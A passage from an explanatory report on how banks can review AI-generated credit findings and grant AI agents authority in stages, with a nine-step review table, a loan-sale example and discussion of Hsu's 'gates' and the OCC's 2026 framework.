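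| **3. Check the data** | A loan-servicing clerk | The ledger entry for each supposed default | Too few defaults remain after corrections | Standard for a model's data; inference for a single claim |
| **4. Test on fresh data** | An analyst outside operations | A test plan dated before the test, and its result | The pattern misses the threshold set in the plan | Standard for models; inference for a single claim |
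| **5. Seek rival explanations** | The credit analyst and loan officers | A list of alternatives and how each one fared | Another cause accounts for the difference | Inference |
| **6. Obtain effective challenge** | The independent risk function | Written objections and replies | A serious objection has no answer, or the price is too low | Standard for models |
| **7. Approve** | One named executive | A signed decision with the estimates behind it | The executive refuses, or the worst loss exceeds the bank's limit | Part standard (clear responsibility), part inference (one signature for one sale) |
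| **8. Act in stages** | The loan sales team | A record of each sale and the limit on the next | New evidence weakens the claim between stages | Inference |
| **9. Monitor** | The credit department, with checks by internal audit | Later defaults among sold and unsold loans | Switchers default no more often than others, which cancels any remaining sales | Standard for models; inference for a completed sale |

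The standards in the last column come mainly from SR 26-2, in which the Federal Reserve and the other agencies list tests that a model's developers may run. These include testing the model on borrowers or periods that the developers did not use to develop it, and critically assessing the quality and relevance of the data.

Steps 1 to 3 could take less than a week. Even if the analyst in step 2 reproduces the agent's figures, the clerk in step 3 may find that 4 of the 11 payments recorded as missed had arrived under new reference numbers. That would leave 7 missed payments among 300 borrowers, when 6 would be usual, and the review would end there.

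Step 4 is quick only if the bank already has records that the agent never read. The dated test plan should specify the definitions and the number of defaults that would confirm the claim.

In step 5, the dates may matter most. Some borrowers may have missed a payment first and then switched processors because their old one dropped them. Defaults would still be just as common among switchers, but the bank would learn nothing new from a switch. Or the restaurants among the borrowers may explain the whole difference, in which case selling all 300 borrowers' loans would mean selling many sound ones.

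The challenger in step 6 has to ask whether the sale makes sense even if the claim is true, since the earlier steps don't test that. The executive in step 7 should then write down the values of *p*, *G* and *L* that the decision relies on. If the sale goes badly, the bank can see which estimate was wrong, and an executive who has to sign beside "*p* = 0.9" may ask where the number came from. Hsu argues that outcomes improve when the people accountable for them are also the people most able to affect them. The executive therefore needs the power to postpone the sale, and the bank should not penalize an executive who misses a sales target by doing so.

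Selling the loans in stages, as in step 8, helps only if the bank learns something before the next stage. At a *p* of 0.139, selling a tenth of the loans still has an expected loss of about $0.9 million, a tenth of the loss from selling them all. After one successful test on fresh data, selling everything at once is the best choice under the formula, but more than a quarter of such findings would still be false, and the inputs are guesses. A cautious bank might first sell $40 million of loans, chosen at random, and look at the next quarter's defaults before selling more. Because the bank chose the first loans at random, the loans it keeps remain a fair sample of the whole group.

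Nine steps would be too many for a small decision. If the note led only to phone calls to three borrowers, the ledger check would be enough. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC wants the degree of human involvement to reflect the system's autonomy, the consequences of its actions and how reversible they are. These three factors can also help a bank decide which steps to skip.

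### Gates between input, co-pilot and agent

The review sequence covers a single finding, but a bank also has to decide how much authority to give the system that produced it. In a 2024 speech, Hsu gave an early account of how to grant that authority in stages, with "clear and effective gates" between input, co-pilot and agent. Before moving to the next stage, a bank should have suitable controls in place and know who is accountable.

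Hsu took the idea from electronic trading. Computers first gave traders information, then helped them trade faster, and finally bought and sold on their own. He noted that guarding against flash crashes, sudden plunges that automated trading has made much more likely, takes far more sophisticated controls than displaying prices on a screen.

He also wanted banks to decide in advance when they would pause, because competition makes it hard to slow down later. He cited the trade in credit and other derivatives between 2002 and 2005, when volumes grew faster than large dealers could confirm their trades. Unconfirmed trades piled up, and errors became more likely to go unnoticed. Some firms held back from fixing the problem partly because they feared losing business if they slowed down. A bank whose agents write more notes than its staff can check may face similar pressure.

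In the first stage, the invented agent would send notes about defaults to a named person. In the second, it might draft a watch list for a credit officer to edit. In the third, it might pause new lending to a borrower for up to two days without approval. The bank could require, say, 30 checked notes, with a minimum share confirmed, before the agent moves to the second stage, and a successful test on past loans before it moves to the third. The bank should write down both requirements before anyone knows how the agent will perform.

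Hsu presented the three phases as conceptual, in a speech that is not binding, but the OCC's 2026 framework applies a related principle. Under the framework, as quoted by Mayer Brown, a bank may classify risk partly by "transfer of agency", meaning how much of the decision has passed from people to the system. Steptoe adds that a change in an agent's authority can materially alter its risk even if the underlying model stays the same, which is a good reason to retest at each gate.

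Gates of this kind are weak in the loan case because the note about payment processors is only an input, the stage with the lightest controls, yet it could lead to a $400 million mistake. The bank therefore also needs limits based on the size of the decision. For example, it could require the full review for any sale above $10 million that relies on an AI-generated finding, whatever stage the system has reached.

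Hsu's speech also describes a real finding that a bank could have tested in stages. In 2023, a bank's chief executive told him that an AI algorithm had identified many people who could safely be given credit cards but whom the bank's usual methods had rejected. The bank could not easily explain the algorithm's decisions. Hsu does not say what the bank did next. A bank in that position could offer cards with a $500 limit to 1,000 of these people, chosen at random. It would risk at most $500,000 of principal, and within a year or two it would have data on whether they repaid. The trial would not help the bank explain to other applicants why the algorithm had rejected them.
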